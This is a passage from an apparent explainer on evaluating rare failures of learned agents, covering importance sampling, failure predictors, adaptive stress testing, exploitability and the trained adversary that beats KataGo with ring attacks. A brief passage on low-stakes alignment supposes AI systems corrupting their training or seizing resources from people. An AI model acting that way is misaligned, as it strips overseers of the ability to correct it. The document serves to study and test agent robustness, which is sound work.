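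The larger obstacle is that a proof needs an exact model of the environment. For the Atari version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that also had a perfect score of 21 points. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that it would always win, because they had no equations for how the game worked. A proof about the delivery robot would also need a model and, like a simulated test, would cover only the conditions that someone had put into that model.

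## Searching for rare failures

Any evaluator with some control over the test conditions can search for failures, whereas an oracle requires a solved game and a proof requires a model of the environment. For example, an evaluator can test how the delivery robot copes with a broken lift by switching the lift off. One episode is enough to see the robot fall on the stairs, but plain Monte Carlo evaluation would take 2,000 deliveries on average to produce a fall.

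However, that episode does not show how often the robot will fall in normal use, because the evaluator chose the conditions. A developer who wants to repair the agent needs examples of failure, and can look for them in any situation and by any method. Someone deciding whether to use the agent needs the failure rate. To estimate it, the evaluator has to know how common each test situation is and test for every kind of failure that contributes much to the total.

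### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way to test suspect situations more often than they occur and still get the right failure rate. Let x be the starting conditions of an episode, P(x) the probability of those conditions in normal use, and f(x) the probability that the agent fails when it starts from them. The failure rate is

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

Now suppose the evaluator draws starting conditions from some other distribution Q, called the *proposal distribution*. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

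$$p = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[w(x)\,C\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here C is 1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The evaluator runs n episodes with conditions drawn from Q, multiplies each C by its weight w(x), and averages the products. The estimate is right on average for any Q that gives positive probability to all conditions under which the agent can fail.

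For the delivery robot, the evaluator might break the lift in half of the test deliveries. Each of these has a weight of 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001, and each delivery with a working lift has a weight of 0.9995/0.5 = 1.999. In 100 rollouts, the lift is broken in about 50, and the robot falls in all of them. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001/100 = 0.0005, which is correct. The number of broken lifts has a standard deviation of 5, so the estimate has a relative error of 10%. Plain Monte Carlo evaluation needs about 200,000 rollouts for the same precision.

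The method takes P(x) as given. An evaluator who believes the lift breaks half as often as it does will estimate the failure rate at half its true value, and more rollouts will not reveal the error.

### A defect that nobody suspected

The improvement depends on the evaluator suspecting the lift. Suppose the robot also slips whenever the floor is wet, which happens in one delivery out of 1,000, independently of the lift. Its true failure rate is now about 0.0015. The evaluator, who has thought only of the lift, runs the same 100 rollouts as before.

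The lift works in about 50 of the rollouts, and there is a 95% chance that the floor is dry in all of them. The estimate is then about 0.0005, a third of the true rate, but its apparent relative error is still 10%. In most of the remaining tests, the robot slips once with the lift working. That fall has a weight of 1.999 and raises the estimate to about 0.02, nearly 14 times the true rate. The estimates average out to 0.0015, as the theory predicts, but few individual tests come close to it. If the evaluator had broken the lift in every rollout, even the average would be wrong.

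A proposal distribution may produce far more failures than normal use and still rarely produce some of the failures that matter. The few samples of those failures then have enormous weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce specified kinds of bad output, calls this problem *under-coverage*.

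A common precaution is *defensive sampling*, in which the evaluator draws a share λ of the rollouts from the normal distribution so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. The delivery robot's test is almost exactly this, with λ = 1/2, and its weights therefore never exceed 2. But a fall on the wet floor still counts about 2,000 times as much as a fall on the stairs, so the cap alone does not make a short test reliable.

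### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Nobody can list by hand all the situations where a complicated agent might fail, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict them. Their *failure predictor* takes the starting conditions x of an episode and estimates f(x), the probability that the agent will fail.

They tested the idea in two simulated environments. In one, an agent drives a car around a track, and a failure is any collision with a wall. The starting condition is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers. The other environment uses the humanoid agent described earlier, and the starting condition is its pose. Each pose came from an episode in which another trained agent stayed on its feet, so most of the falls were probably avoidable.

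Uesato and colleagues trained the failure predictor on records from the humanoid agent's own training, when earlier versions of it fell much more often. The finished agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, so even many runs of it might produce only two or three falls, too few for a network to learn much from. The predictor's input also included how far the version in each record had progressed in training and how much random exploration it was using. Collecting these records required no extra episodes, because the agent's training had already produced them.

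To see why this might work, suppose the failure probability is the product of two factors, g(x) for the difficulty of the starting conditions and h for the weakness of the agent. A version of the agent that fails 1,000 times as often gives 1,000 times as many examples from which to learn g. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the finished agent, because hardly any examples show how weak that agent is. But an error in h multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so the predictor still ranks the starting conditions correctly. Both the search for a failure and the estimate of the failure rate depend only on the relative sizes of the predictions.

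To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 starting conditions for driving, or 10,000 for the humanoid, from the usual distribution and ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted failure probability. If the agent succeeded, they drew a new set and tried again. They resampled instead of searching for the most dangerous conditions overall because the predictor might be wrong about those, and testing a different candidate each time reduces the effect of any one error.

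### Why the best proposal uses a square root

Estimating the failure rate requires a proposal distribution, and it may seem natural to test each situation in proportion to how often it leads to failure. That turns out to be a poor choice. The estimate is right on average whatever the proposal, so the best proposal is the one that makes it vary least. Because C is always 0 or 1, C² equals C, and the variance of one rollout's contribution is

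$$\mathrm{Var}(wC) = \sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 f(x)}{Q(x)} - p^2$$

Testing one situation more often means testing others less, which lowers some terms of the sum and raises others. At the best Q, no small shift of probability between two situations reduces the total. This requires P(x)²f(x)/Q(x)² to be the same for every situation the evaluator tests, and taking the square root gives

$$Q^*(x) = \frac{P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}}{\sum_{x'} P(x')\sqrt{f(x')}}$$

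Suppose a humanoid starts in one of two equally common poses. It always falls from pose A and falls from pose B 1% of the time. Under the formula, the evaluator tests A ten times as often as B, which gives about a fifth of the variance of plain Monte Carlo evaluation. Testing A 100 times as often, in proportion to the failure probabilities, gives the same variance as plain Monte Carlo, because falls from pose B would then be very rare but each would have a weight of 50.5.

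*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of language models on benchmarks they have almost mastered, gives the ideal proposal as proportional to P(x)f(x), without the square root. The two formulas agree when the same starting conditions always produce the same result, because f(x) is then 0 or 1 and equals its own square root. In the simulations of Uesato and colleagues, chance events after the start could affect the outcome, so their formula needs the square root. The square root would also be needed for a language model that answers the same question correctly only some of the time.

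With the failure predictor in place of the true f, the procedure for estimating the failure rate is short:

1. Draw starting conditions x from the normal distribution.
2. Keep them with probability √f(x). Otherwise discard them and draw again.
3. Run the agent from the conditions kept, and record whether it fails.
4. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
5. After T episodes, divide the total by T and multiply by the average of √f(x) over a large fresh sample from the normal distribution.

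Steps 1 and 2 sample conditions from the proposal distribution, and steps 4 and 5 apply the weights. Only step 3 runs the agent, which uses by far the most resources. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it as long as f(x) is never zero where the agent can fail.

### How much faster the search was

The episode counts and times to a first failure in this table are expected values for the median of five trained agents. The last two rows give the number of episodes needed for the estimated failure rate to be within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of tests.

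| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to a first failure, plain Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to a first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to a first failure, plain Monte Carlo | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to a first failure, with predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, plain Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
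| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

On the humanoid, the predictor reduced the amount of testing needed to find a failure by a factor of more than 3,000, but it reduced the amount needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. A search can focus on the situations the predictor ranks highest and stop at the first failure, but a good estimate also has to include lower-ranked situations, because the agent sometimes fails in those too.

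A simpler method also beat plain testing. Uesato and colleagues reran the finished humanoid agents from the starting poses that had caused falls during training, most recent first. This took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. For one of the five agents, though, none of the old poses caused a fall. It had learned to handle them but still fell from other poses.

The predictor also helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at different points in training. In plain Monte Carlo evaluation, 36 of them never failed, so an evaluator could only have picked one of the 36 at random. Using the predictor, the researchers selected a version at least three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain Monte Carlo evaluation.

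This is strong evidence for the method in these two environments, because the researchers could check its estimates against very long plain tests, including 20 million humanoid episodes. An evaluator who needs the method because plain testing would take too long cannot check its estimates this way.

### When the finished agent fails in new ways

The approach assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the failures of the finished one. Suppose earlier versions of the delivery robot waited safely beside a broken lift, and the robot didn't learn to use the stairs until near the end of training. The predictor would then learn from the earlier records that broken lifts are harmless, and the search would avoid the one situation in which the finished robot fails. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing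 like earlier ones.

They describe some protection against this. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the danger, which is safer than underestimating it, because an underestimate leads the evaluator to neglect a situation. Their humanoid predictor also gives a higher failure probability to poses unlike any in its training data. And an evaluator can run plain Monte Carlo evaluation alongside the guided test, then use the plain estimate if plain testing finds several failures and the guided estimate otherwise. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it does not help with a new kind of failure that is too rare for plain testing to find, which is where the evaluator most needs help.

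The method also draws all its candidates from the usual distribution of starting conditions, so it could find the broken lift but never the loading yard, because no delivery starts there.

### Mazes built to defeat the agent

An evaluator can instead change the environment until the agent fails. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues did this with agents that navigate to a goal through automatically generated 3D mazes from a first-person view. The agents matched human performance on average.

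The researchers searched for maze layouts on which the agents did badly. DeepMind's research post *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, which also covers the failure predictor, describes the search as minimising the agent's expected reward directly, without gradients. Such a search tries changes to the layout and keeps those that lower the agent's reward. It needs no failure predictor and no knowledge of how the agent works.

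The agents failed to find the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes. Different agents often failed in the same mazes, even when their neural networks were very different. This suggests that the failures came partly from something the agents shared, such as the mazes they had trained on, and not only from chance in individual training runs.

It is unclear from the published abstract whether the altered mazes lie outside the training distribution. Ruderman and colleagues ask whether that distribution contains "important biases" and describe the results as failures of generalisation, so the generator probably produced such mazes rarely or never. If it can produce them, they resemble the broken lift and slightly lower the agent's expected return; otherwise they resemble the loading yard and do not affect it. Either way, the search found a real weakness, but it could not measure how often the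 weakness would matter because it did not sample mazes with known probabilities.

Finding a single maze that defeats an agent also does not explain why the agent fails. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) identifies the features that make navigation hard for a particular agent and uses them to generate new training environments. The success rate of one agent, DD-PPO, was 28.5 points lower in houses where the target was visible from few places in its room. Another agent, Uni-NaVid, had its largest drop, 37.3 points, when it had to cover much of the route before the target came into view. These weaknesses are far from rare, but an evaluator can use a feature such as "target hidden until late" to measure how often a problem occurs, which is not possible with a single maze.

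### The cross-entropy method and adaptive stress testing

A failure predictor needs records of failures, but the *cross-entropy method* can start without any and improve the proposal distribution in rounds. In each round, the evaluator draws situations from the current proposal, runs the agent, and adjusts the proposal to make the situations that led to failure more likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses this method with defensive sampling. It reports that language models' failures were concentrated in certain regions of the space of test questions, which the proposal can learn to sample more often.

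When failures are very rare, the early rounds contain none, so there is no data for fitting the proposal. The usual solution is a graded score, such as how close the car came to the wall. The evaluator first fits the proposal to the tenth of episodes in which the car came closest, then lowers the distance cutoff over later rounds until collisions appear. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether each episode failed, and estimated that the cross-entropy method would then need far more than 300,000 humanoid episodes to find a good proposal.

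*Adaptive stress testing* treats the search itself as a reinforcement learning problem. A second program, the solver, controls whatever the agent does not: sensor errors, the movements of pedestrians, whether the lift works. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes its aim as

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E$$

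where the actions a are the solver's disturbances and E is the set of failure states. In words, the solver looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. It earns more reward for likelier disturbances and, as *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) explains, pays a penalty if the episode ends without a failure. The designer can also reduce the penalty for near misses, which gives the solver something to learn from before it has caused any failures.

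For the delivery robot, the solver might find that it crashes when two people step into its path at awkward moments, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, which makes the sequence a one-in-a-million event. A broken lift causes a fall with a probability of 1 in 2,000, so it is the better answer because it is more likely. But the total failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. If 10,000 different sequences of events each cause a crash with a probability of one in a million, and no two can occur in the same delivery, together they cause a crash in one of every 100 deliveries, which is 20 times the rate of falls caused by the broken lift.

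The method has proved useful on real safety software. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee and Mengshoel, 2018) applied it to a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft, to search for the most likely ways two aircraft could come dangerously close. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used it to search for inconsistencies in the flight paths that an aircraft's computer predicts, and found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline methods did.

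A solver that controls the surroundings can also cause failures that no agent could have avoided. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) found that the method tended to cause such failures in tests of self-driving cars and kept returning the same few types of failure. Adding knowledge about driving to the solver's reward produced a more varied and useful set of failures.

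Lee and Mengshoel's *differential* version helps identify real mistakes by searching for situations in which one system fails and another does not. If the other system had the same information and control, its success shows that the failure was avoidable. A developer can also compare an updated agent with the old one to see whether the update introduced new failures.

### Trucks, robots and language models

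Until recently, researchers had mostly demonstrated learned search methods on simple academic driving planners. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial planner, in this case for a self-driving truck. The study also used diffusion-based failure sampling, in which a generative model learns to produce disturbances that lead to failures. In simulation, both methods found failures where plain Monte Carlo testing found none.

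The researchers then used principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many related measurements with a few numbers, to find typical patterns in the sensor errors that had caused the failures. They reproduced these patterns in other driving scenarios. This is good evidence that directed search works on real driving software, but weaker evidence about how often the truck would fail on the road, since that also depends on how often such sensor errors occur.

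The same approach can estimate failure rates for robots. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) studies a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, with a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000. At that rate, a test of 50 episodes on a physical robot would show no failures 98% of the time. The study therefore uses importance sampling, with a defensive mixture that gives every scenario some chance of selection.

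If the evaluator changes conditions throughout an episode instead of only at the start, the episode's weight is the product of the weights at every step, which can become extremely large or small. A weight of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a product of about 14,000, and a weight of 0.9 gives less than 0.00003. A few episodes may then dominate the estimate, so changing only the starting conditions, as Uesato and colleagues did, is often safer.

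Recent work on language models also uses a more failure-prone version of the system being tested. Uesato and colleagues used weaker agents to learn where to look for failures, then ran the finished agent. With a language model, the evaluator can instead sample answers from the failure-prone model and weight each bad answer by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the failure-prone one. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the ideal failure-prone model makes every kind of bad answer more likely by a similar factor, which keeps the weights stable.

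*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates a target model's failure rate in two ways from a single batch of an amplified model's answers. In one illustrative batch, 124 of 1,024 answers were failures. The first method uses importance sampling to reweight those failures. The second extrapolates from the amplified model to the target, on the assumption that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly between them. The paper reports the extrapolated estimate and uses importance sampling as a cross-check.

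If the two estimates differ greatly, the evaluator knows something is wrong, which is an advantage over having only one. Agreement is less conclusive because both estimates rely on the same 124 failures. If the target model sometimes fails in a way that the amplified model almost never does, both estimates may miss it.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist, because the evaluator may have looked in the wrong places. According to DeepMind's post, no amount of testing can formally guarantee a system's behaviour. The post also warns that many image recognition models seemed robust against weak attacks but got almost every image wrong under stronger ones. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that methods designed to find individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the space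 of failures.

But an unsuccessful search can still be evidence, and sometimes the evaluator can calculate how strong it is. Suppose a developer repairs the delivery robot and tests it on 1,000 deliveries, half of them with a broken lift, and it never fails. By the rule of three, it fails in at most about 0.6% of deliveries with a broken lift. Since only one delivery in 2,000 has a broken lift, broken lifts cause at most about three failures per million deliveries. Establishing the same limit for all failures by testing on ordinary deliveries would take about a million deliveries without a failure. The 500 deliveries with a working lift show only that the robot fails in at most about 0.6% of such deliveries, so failures with other causes could still be much more common.

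A search guided by a predictor gives no such simple limit unless the evaluator also tracks the weights. Its value as evidence depends on how likely it was to find a defect if one existed. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has a serious defect. If a search that would find such a defect 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 47%.

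An evaluator can measure how well a search finds failures by trying it on agents with known defects, such as earlier versions of the same agent or copies with a deliberately added fault. The humanoid search of Uesato and colleagues needed between 19 and 56 episodes on average to make each of five agents fall. If a sixth agent survived 1,000 episodes chosen in the same way, it would almost certainly be more reliable than the other five when starting from poses that the predictor rates as dangerous, but it might still fall from a pose rated as safe.

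## Opponents trained to exploit an agent

The searches in the last section mostly changed an episode's starting conditions. In a game, a hostile opponent can start from the normal position and use legal moves to steer play towards positions that the agent handles badly.

### A win rate depends on both players

A program's win rate depends partly on its opponent, whose moves help determine which positions come up and whether the program's mistakes affect the result. Suppose a program always loses from one kind of position and wins every other game. If its usual opponents reach such a position once in 1,000 games, its win rate is 99.9%. Against an opponent that can create such a position in 19 of every 20 games, its win rate is 5%.

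In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues used A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a program to play Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. They matched it against CFR+, whose strategy is very close to a Nash equilibrium, and the A2C program lost 0.72 points per game on average. The best possible opponent would have won about 2.4 points per game, slightly more than it could win from a player who acts at random. CFR+ won only 30% of the points available because an equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit weak opponents.

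### Exploitability

*Exploitability* measures a policy by its result against the worst opponent it could face. Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let v(π, σ) be the expected return of policy π against opponent σ, and let v* be the value of the game, which is the highest expected return that any policy can guarantee. Then

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi,\sigma)$$

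The opponent that achieves this minimum is a *best response* to π. Exploitability is zero if the policy secures the game's value against every opponent, as a weak solution does.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0:

| Policy | Score against a random player | Score against "always scissors" | Score against a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
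| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most exploitable policy gets the best score against "always scissors".

In many games the two players have different roles, such as moving first or second, so Timbers and colleagues average the loss across both roles. They do not need to know v*, because the two players' values are negatives of each other and cancel in the average. *ApproxED* (2023) describes the same quantity as how much players could gain if each changed strategy alone.

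Exploitability is a coarse measure in games without chance or hidden information. If a deterministic program loses one game, its opponent can win again by repeating the same moves. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is therefore as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how hard it is to learn to beat the program, for instance by how much training it takes.

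### Training an approximate best response

Finding an exact best response requires searching the whole game, which is impossible for chess or Go. Timbers and colleagues train an opponent instead. They freeze the policy being tested, so its replies become part of the opponent's environment, and the best response is the optimal policy in that environment. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it.

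Their method, *approximate best response*, combines a neural network with search, as AlphaZero does. The search uses the frozen policy itself to predict that policy's replies. In poker, where the adversary cannot see the other player's cards, the search samples possible hands according to how likely they are given the frozen policy's actions so far.

The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better adversary might win more. For any opponent σ,

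$$v^* - v(\pi,\sigma) \le \mathrm{expl}(\pi)$$

Timbers and colleagues checked how close the bound comes to the true exploitability of simple two-player Texas hold'em policies, which they could calculate. Against a policy that acts at random, their trained adversary won 99% of the possible amount, while an older method with hand-written poker knowledge won 65%. Against a policy that always calls, the trained adversary won only 69% and the older method won 99%. An evaluator using only one method would have badly underestimated one policy's exploitability.

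The adversary may also fail to find a weakness. In chess, it learned to beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but not later ones. The researchers suspected that it never won against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The later versions were not especially strong players, and the adversary's failure to beat them is weak evidence that they had no exploitable flaws.

In Go, the adversary learned to beat another AlphaZero-style program no matter how much the program searched, but it did so by exploiting the scoring rules. The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full, and the program then passed in a position it wrongly rated as a certain win. Human players would have removed the adversary's dead stones and given the program the game.

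### The attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes training an adversary to exploit the Go program KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. The adversary started from a random network, played all its training games against frozen KataGo networks, and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early versions of KataGo first, then later ones, then the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

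The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, under a computer ruleset that counts dead stones left on the board. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against this defended version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, and got a second adversary with a completely different strategy. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

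Search does not remove the weakness. Search is measured in *visits* per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines. The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than any human, yet the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the defended version and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the original still lost 72% of 50 games. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties.

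If the players take each colour equally often, the fair result is a 50% win rate. The adversary's 95.7% win rate therefore means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.457, out of a maximum of 0.5. It also proves that KataGo makes mistakes, since a perfect player could not lose from the empty board both as Black and as White.

### Amateurs beat the adversary

According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, Tony Wang, a novice, beat the adversary convincingly. This suggests that Wang and colleagues had not simply trained a better Go player. The results form a circle, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and a novice beats the adversary.

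Winning is *transitive* if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Rating systems that give each player a single number rely on something like this. Under the usual Elo formula, a 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so a rating based only on these games would place the adversary far above KataGo and every human. Earlier work had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which would make such an attack unlikely to succeed against a program at KataGo's level.

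The lack of transitivity shows that the adversary wins by using a specific weakness in KataGo. It also shows that an agent that has beaten every strong opponent so far may still be highly exploitable. The comparison with the novice is slightly unfair, because the adversary's search predicted his moves as if he were KataGo, but the adversary plays poorly in other ways too. In a discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), KataGo's developer, David Wu, noted that the adversary often reaches a winning position and then blunders several times before winning. KataGo never punishes these blunders, so the adversary never learns that they are mistakes.

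This dependence on one opponent also makes the adversary less effective against other programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates understate how widespread the weakness is. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without computer help, with each program searching 100,000 positions per move. Other players have used the same idea against several more programs.

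### Why self-play missed it

Wu gave a likely explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group of stones can survive, a player has to count its liberties, the empty points next to it. Wu suspects that KataGo's network counts them by passing totals from stone to neighbouring stone. This works if the group branches like a tree. In a large ring, the totals can travel all the way around, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. In test positions, breaking the ring made the error disappear even when the inner group stayed surrounded.

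Wu estimated that vulnerable rings of this size arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games, so self-play does very little to train the network to count in a better way. He was over 70% confident that this was the main reason.

### Three defences and the new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it with 0.08% of self-play games starting from positions where the ring attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This soon stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network searching only 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

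Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each result:

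| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
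| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 91% in the first row comes from a new kind of attack. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. More search largely fixes this. The other attacks in the table all use rings with different shapes from the original ring.

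By May 2024, KataGo had trained on positions from both attacks on its December version. It still lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits to an adversary that built bigger, longer rings. The December version had lost 27% with the same amount of search. The two versions faced different adversaries, and each adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on what a better one could achieve, so the higher loss rate does not mean that five more months of training made KataGo easier to exploit.

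After the nine rounds of training, the program beat every adversary it had trained against, usually by a wide margin. But the training also made it weaker in ordinary games, 66% of which the undefended KataGo won against the final program at 4,096 visits. The program did better against one of the new adversaries, whose win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096.

The transformer experiment tested whether convolutional networks caused the vulnerability. The original adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games without further training and in 78% after retraining. This is evidence against convolutions being the only cause, but the transformer was a weaker player than KataGo and had far less training. The retrained adversary had also used more computation than the transformer, though mostly in its earlier training against KataGo.

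An adversary with a 42% win rate does worse than a copy of the program, which would win half its games. By the inequality above, this win rate gives no positive lower bound on exploitability. The way the adversary wins still reveals serious mistakes by the program. Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur could defend against these attacks virtually every time, in most cases by capturing the group inside the ring before losing the ring itself. They call a system *human-robust* if an ordinary skilled person could not do consistently and substantially better by taking over at well-chosen moments. None of the defended programs met this standard.

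Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the 2024 results, explained why fixing one attack does little against the next. The ring may be large or small, the group inside may be alive or dead, and either may be in a race with other groups. Self-play explores few of the enormous number of combinations. An adversary needs only one that works, so its training finds that one and leaves the other flaws undiscovered.

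Later work has not clearly fixed this weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers and cut the original adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they started every game from one of 24 openings that already contained a ring, and did not train a new adversary against their network. Earlier defences also stopped old attacks easily, so this result is evidence that the network handles rings better, but not that it is hard to exploit. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still uses the KataGo attack as a leading example of the problem. It also describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation because it searches for situations that defeat an agent without training an adversary. KataGo has continued to train since May 2024, so the 56% figure does not describe its current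 networks. No published test seems to show a newer version withstanding a freshly trained adversary.

### Do positions that hardly ever occur count?

Vulnerable rings are too rare in normal games to make much difference to KataGo's ordinary win rate, so some people think the attack matters little. One commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* called it "a curiosity at best" and expected further training to remove it, but that had not happened by May 2024.

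Yet KataGo reaches these positions from an empty board through its own choices. Every move in the game is legal, and the ring consists of KataGo's own stones. The delivery robot, by contrast, enters the loading yard only if someone puts it there. Another group of researchers did put KataGo in positions it would not have reached itself, by adding two bad moves to the board. Wang and colleagues objected that KataGo would not have played one of the moves then recorded as its own, and that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could just make it resign. Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

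A second complaint is that no human champion would let a challenger practise against a perfect copy of them millions of times. This is a reason not to call the adversary a better player than KataGo. But anyone can download KataGo and practise against it, and a person can use the attack without that practice. Pelrine won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help during play. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to any opponent.

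The objection is stronger against the attacks that rely on scoring, since KataGo would have won those games under ordinary human scoring. But KataGo had trained and was playing under the computer ruleset, so passing was a mistake judged by its own reward.

The two sides apply different standards. Those who dismiss the attack ask for a policy whose expected return is close to the maximum against the opponents it usually meets. KataGo comes close to this against people who do not know about its weakness. Those who take the attack seriously ask for a policy that secures the game's value from the opening position against any opponent, which means its exploitability is zero. KataGo fails this standard, although it is the loosest of the three for play against the best opponent. Wu accepts both assessments, and told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not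 "superhuman in the worst cases".

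## When average performance is enough

If KataGo loses to an adversary, its owner can start another game, but the same failure rate would be intolerable in software that lands aircraft. People who disagree about rare mistakes often have different uses in mind. Even for the same use, some argue that expected return is the right target and perfect play is a waste of effort, while others argue that one error can outweigh everything the agent gains from its good episodes.

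### Low-stakes settings

Suppose the delivery robot's owner earns £1 for each successful delivery and pays £50 for the parcel lost in each fall. In ten million deliveries, the robot falls about 5,000 times, so the owner earns nearly £10 million and pays about £250,000 for lost parcels. Preventing every fall would save that £250,000 and bring in about £5,000 more in fees, so a repair that costs more than £255,000 is not worth making.

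In *low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes "if we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The situation is low-stakes only if AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from people, because retraining would come too late if they could.

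Retraining means developers don't have to anticipate every difficult situation. When conditions change, the system does badly for a while and then adapts. Suppose the robot makes 200 deliveries a day and its developers retrain it every week. If it moves to the building where the lift is broken half the time, it will fall about 700 times in the first week, at a cost of £35,000. Retraining can then teach it to use the ramp, provided it sometimes tries the ramp. Christiano likewise assumes that the system sometimes acts at random to explore.

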